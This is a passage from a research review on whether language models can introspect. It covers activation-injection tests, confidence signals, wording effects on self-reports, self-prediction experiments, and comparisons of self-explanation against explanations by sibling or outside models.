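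The researchers argue that the models detect a disturbance and then guess at its content. Correct guesses became much rarer when the researchers stopped steering before the model began its answer, which suggests that the steering had been pushing the right word into the text. They also asked Qwen about things that could not be true. At a setting where it detected injections well, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported real injections more often than that, so it was detecting some of them, but a claim to have noticed something was weak evidence by itself.

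Martorell and Bianchi found a similar problem with ratings. A happiness rating should be more closely related to the wellbeing probe than to the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. But ratings were most closely related to the matching probe in only nine of the 32 combinations of model and state, when about eight would be expected by chance. Larger models did no better, and in Gemma they did slightly worse.

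### Information that shows up only in confidence

A model can fail to mention a change even when its activations contain clear evidence of it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on standard test questions. The models then had to say whether their computation had changed and how confident they were. In matched runs, Ferrara asked the same questions without altering anything.

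None of the models reliably distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones. The largest part of the study contained 11,216 matched pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For one altered and one unaltered run chosen at random, these models' answers put the two in the right order 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. A probe trained on the same activations identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral.

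Every usable answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 86% when that was true and 62% when it was false. If one true and one false answer were picked at random, the true one would have the higher confidence about 65% of the time. Confidence also predicted whether the answer was correct in one other model, GLM-4-9B, but Ferrara considers this result only suggestive because it was the second-highest of eight and only slightly above chance.

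Disturbing a model's activations may make it less certain of any answer, so Qwen's lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean that it detected the change. Still, a researcher who recorded only yes-or-no answers would have missed the signal, and a comparison of model sizes could miss one in the same way.

Ferrara's results can't show a trend with size. Ferrara tested Qwen 2.5 at both 0.5B and 7B, but the smaller model failed to give a usable answer in more than 80% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B scored at chance in Ferrara's tests. This doesn't conflict with the study where it reached 88% at locating injections, because it also showed no real detection on that study's yes-or-no question. A model can evidently point to the altered sentence without being able to say whether anything was altered.

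After Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to report such changes, the copy answered correctly in all 100 test runs with a change and all 100 without one. As with the Llama models, the ability to report them depended heavily on training.

### Reports that change with the wording

A model's reports can depend as much on how researchers describe the situation as on the internal state they want to measure. When Lindsey left out the explanation about injected thoughts and asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

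*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested how wording affects GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that always rejected it with a new complaint. With each action, they rated from 1 to 7 how unpleasant their current state was. They could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and returning them to a neutral state, but it only sent back a message saying that the reset was complete.

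After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with, to 1.52 for Gemini. A neutrally described tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. The soothing description was enough to produce the full drop, even when paired with a more neutral message.

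Some of the drop might have happened without the tool. Its description told models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have done so when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The neutral tool came with no such instruction. Szeider also didn't read any activations, and acknowledges that the description might have changed an internal state that the models then reported faithfully. Probing the activations before and after each use of the tool could help distinguish these possibilities.

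The four models each come from a different company, so the study does not directly test the effect of size. But if a larger model attends more closely to such descriptions than a smaller model in the same family, its ratings could shift more for that reason alone.

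## Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider can

An accurate self-report is evidence of self-knowledge only if an outsider could not have written it. Another model could often use common sense to guess why the first one chose a flat. If it had also seen a hundred of the first model's choices, it could probably have estimated how much weight the first model gave each feature too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people can know their own mental states in some way that nobody else can. For a language model, *privileged access* means having information about itself that an outsider could not get from its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a model may need the right prompting or training to use this information, and that having it should make the model better than others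 at interpreting its own behaviour.

Researchers can't compare a model with every possible outsider, so they pick one for each study, and a weak one makes the model look good. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a strict standard. As Singh and colleagues summarize it, the model must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation. The study asked four models to write a sentence and judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that makes word choice more or less random. Any careful reader can attempt this too, by guessing that a rambling sentence came from a high temperature. The models also judged the temperature behind other models' sentences, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they did no better on their own.

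Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires *second-order computation*, meaning that the report comes from a representation of the model's own representations. A model that labels a film review negative uses activations that represent the review's tone, but this isn't introspection. A second-order representation would be about those activations, for example by encoding that the label was only a guess.

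Accuracy alone can't show whether a model represents its own state as such. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate, and it would use information that isn't in the input, but it wouldn't have such a representation. Ruling out this kind of mechanism would take evidence about the model's internal organization.

### What the input already gives away

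Sometimes an outsider needs very little information to match the model. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", each with a label that a probe for ethical violations had calculated from the model's own activations. The model then labelled new sentences fairly accurately. It could have done this by reading its activations, but also by judging the ethics of each sentence.

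Singh and colleagues removed that shortcut by shuffling the ethical labels before they trained the probe. The new labels still described a real property of the activations, but one with no obvious meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave similar results.

They also re-examined a test in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured the true answer (Paris) and the false one (Rome). Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true answer and 54% about the false one. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, while its classifier scored 57% and 50%. The models may still have used their activations, but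 this test can't show whether they did.

Injection tests avoid this problem because the text stays the same while the activations change. An outsider who can read the activations may still do better than the model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier picked out the altered sentence 99.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the 32B model itself. The classifier beat chance even when the network had random weights, so finding the sentence doesn't require a general ability to inspect one's own computation.

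### Models that predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, gave the outsider much more help. They asked a model about a property of an answer it hadn't yet given, such as the answer's second character. If the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained another model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task.

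| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it, so the result can't be due to one being the better predictor overall. More data doesn't seem to close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples in a separate analysis. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than an outside model did, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o aren't two sizes of the same model, so this is poor evidence about the effect of size.

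A reader commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the experiment, suggested that the trained models simply reword the question. A model asked what the second character of its output would be could treat this as a request for the second character of the answer. Binder and colleagues suspect a similar process they call self-simulation, in which the model computes its answer internally and then uses it to determine the property.

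Simulating its own decision would give the model an advantage because an outsider can't run the model's computation. Singh and colleagues accept that as privileged access but not as second-order computation. The simulation would also help only a little to explain the decision. A model that simulated its choice between two flats could learn which one it would pick, but it would have to repeat the simulation with different prices to learn how much price affected the choice.

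### How much similarity explains

A model may also predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because the two models differ. Someone from Leeds may predict another Leeds resident's choice of words better than a Texan can, without access to that person's mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore asked in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* whether a model has an advantage over others that behave almost exactly like it.

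They tested 21 open models from 1.5B to 405B, including four sizes of Qwen 2.5, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the log probabilities the model gave to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

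For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which of two sentences was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. They then correlated every model's replies with every model's direct preferences, using 294 sentence pairs and excluding those on which nearly all the models agreed.

A model's replies matched its own preferences no better than they matched the preferences of a version trained from different starting weights, or of a model of another size in the same family. They matched unrelated models' preferences slightly worse, with a correlation about 0.03 lower, but this difference disappeared once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models' direct preferences were. The correlation between a model's replies and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. The results were similar when the models chose the next word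 in news articles, encyclopedia entries or random strings of words.

Larger models' replies matched their own preferences more closely, but they also matched other large models' preferences more closely. An analysis of only the largest models again found no extra agreement between a model's replies and its own preferences. Song and colleagues suggest that larger models understand such questions better. In a study that compared each model only with itself, the closer match could easily have looked like self-knowledge that grows with size.

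Unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't train the models to answer questions about themselves, so they may have missed an ability that training could bring out. But Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies without controlling for how similar the models were, which may have enlarged the gap they found.

### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations, which neither of those studies did. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They scored both explanations by normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of an observer's prediction errors that an explanation removes. The table shows averages for the three strongest models in each family.

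| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were consistently more useful, but the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The advantage can't come entirely from rereading earlier reasoning, because the Gemma models, which don't reason at length before answering, also showed the advantage.

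The example of the saleswoman shows where the advantage may come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave her company, but GPT-5.2 cited her short time there, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the five observers read Claude's explanation instead of GPT-5.2's, all of them guessed GPT-5.2's prediction for the second employee incorrectly.

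But Claude had been explaining its own answer. It hadn't seen GPT-5.2's other decisions or tried to explain them, so an outsider who had studied them might have done better. The swap shows that two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and that each model's explanation fits its own reasons slightly better. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, but establishing that would require comparing the model's explanations with those of a better-informed outsider.

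The advantage also doesn't change consistently with size. Including the smaller models raised it from 3.0 to 4.0 points in Qwen 3 but lowered it from 1.7 to 0.8 in Gemma 3. The substitutes always came from another family, so the experiment doesn't show how well an explanation from another model in the same family would have worked.

### An 8B model explained by its 70B sibling

One study does include siblings of different sizes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to something recognizable, such as city names. Each explainer received the direction as part of its input and described what it represented. To score a description, the researchers had another model use it to predict when the feature would be active, then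 correlated the predictions with the real activations. They also tested the explainers on whole activations and on differences between pairs of activations. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
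| Llama 3.1 70B, new conversion | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared conversion | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

The 70B model needed a conversion layer to read the 8B's activations, which have a different number of components from its own. The 70B did worst when that layer started from random values. When Li and colleagues first trained the layer to line up the two models' activations, the 70B almost matched the 8B on new features but remained well behind on the other two tests. Much of the larger model's difficulty therefore came from reading the smaller one's activations, and a better conversion might help further.

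Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. Success seems to depend on having activations in a format similar to the target model's, which a closely related model can also have. The explainers received the directions they had to describe, so the test shows which model can interpret that information best, but not whether any model has exclusive access to it.

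Li and colleagues also tested explanations of decisions. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to predict whether removing the hint would change an answer and, if so, to what. Each model explained both itself and the other. The table shows how often both parts of the prediction were right.

| Explainer | Explaining Llama | Explaining Qwen |
|---|---|---|
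| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.1% | 62.7% |

Each model explained itself better than it explained the other, but Qwen was much better than Llama even at explaining Llama. Skill can therefore outweigh any advantage a model has in explaining itself. The evidence for privileged access is also weak here. Qwen may have scored higher on itself because it has privileged access to its own decisions or because its answers are easier to predict. Llama's results can't help to decide between these explanations, because it predicted the new answers no better than chance.

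*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage with nearly the same pair. It trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how edits to realistic conversations would change a model's behaviour. After training on the same claims, each model judged the other's behaviour as well as the other judged its own. One possible reason is that a model can simulate a one-letter answer more easily than a long reply. Binder and colleagues found that models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character.

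### The missing comparison between siblings

Models in the same family make a hard test because they learn from similar text and often decide alike. A 32B model might explain a 4B model's decision by explaining what it would have done itself. If two models decide exactly alike, a correct explanation of one is also correct for the other, even if both have perfect self-knowledge. The test therefore needs cases where they decide differently.

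In a full experiment, every size would explain every size. Suppose the researchers fit a formula to each model's choices, give all the explainers the same record of those choices, and count how often an explainer names the factor that mattered most. If the models differed only in general skill, the percentages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Explainer | Explaining the 4B | Explaining the 14B | Explaining the 32B |
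|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| 14B | 52 | 48 | 44 |
| 32B | 60 | 56 | 52 |

The 32B is better at explaining every model, and no model does especially well on itself. For the 4B and 32B, the subtraction from the film-review example gives (40 + 52) − (32 + 60), or zero. The self-explanation scores on the diagonal rise from 40 to 52, so a study that tested each model only on itself would find that faithfulness improves with size.

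Suppose the self-explanation scores were 42, 54 and 64, with everything else unchanged. Self-explanation would then lead by (42 + 64) − (32 + 60), or 14 points, for the 4B and 32B, by 8 points for the 4B and 14B, and by 18 for the 14B and 32B. Each figure is the sum of two models' advantages in explaining themselves, so the researchers could use all three to calculate each model's advantage, which would be 2 points for the 4B, 6 for the 14B and 12 for the 32B. That pattern would suggest that self-knowledge grows with size. With only two sizes, the researchers could calculate the sum of the two advantages but not each one separately.

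Similarity could also raise models' scores for explaining themselves, since every model resembles itself most. The experiment would therefore need the control that Song and colleagues used, and ideally a twin of each model with different starting weights. If a model explained itself better than its twin could after both had studied the same choices, general skill and family resemblance would be unlikely to account for the difference.

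Song and colleagues filled in such a grid for judgments about language and found no special advantage when a model was paired with itself. For explanations, Li and colleagues filled in two of the four cells for one pair of models from the same family. They had both the 8B and the 70B explain the 8B, but had neither explain the 70B, so their results can't separate the effect of self-knowledge from the larger model's trouble with an unfamiliar format.

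### Facts a model has learned about itself

Training can also teach a model a fact about itself without giving it the ability to introspect. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which it probably learned from its training data or read in its prompt. The models trained on Macbeth's choices might likewise have repeated a stored fact about Macbeth's tastes. A larger model might simply remember more such facts.

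If a model predicts its behaviour from a stored description of itself, its predictions should go out of date when that behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict itself, then trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On prompts where the further training had changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

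Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Introspective Coupling*. They recorded how Qwen 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then trained it to say how removing the hint would change its answer. The explanations counted as correct always described the original model. A second part of the training penalized the model for departing from its original answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat.

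The model's explanations changed as its behaviour drifted. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fit the new behaviour better 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments about Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. Memorized explanations would have fit the old behaviour better.

The researchers also had a second copy of the original Qwen learn from the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. This outsider explained the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the drifted model itself. Both started from the same weights, so this is a much harder test than comparing Qwen with Llama, and the result is good evidence of privileged access on this task.

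The same happened with behaviour the model learned in training. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions about imaginary science, without showing it any explanations of the answers. Qwen correctly explained the effect of hints for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen.

Some evidence also suggests that the explanations were grounded. When the researchers transferred activations from one question to another, the transfers that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, up from 0.20 before training. For the answer the model would give without the hint, however, the link appeared in only one of the two directions they tested.

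Self-simulation could explain most of this. The question is in the model's context, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint, and the result will automatically reflect its current behaviour. That would be more than recalling a stored description, but it needn't involve second-order computation. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have metacognitive awareness.

The effect also depends on how the model is trained. When Qwen was trained without the penalty for changing its answers, its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new one. Training small adapters didn't produce the effect either, even though the model's behaviour still drifted.

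Guo and colleagues found the effect in Qwen 3 4B and 32B as well, but they trained the 32B with a large adapter and the smaller models in full, so the results aren't directly comparable across sizes. Each model also explained only itself, so we don't know whether the 32B could have explained the 4B as well as the 4B explained itself.
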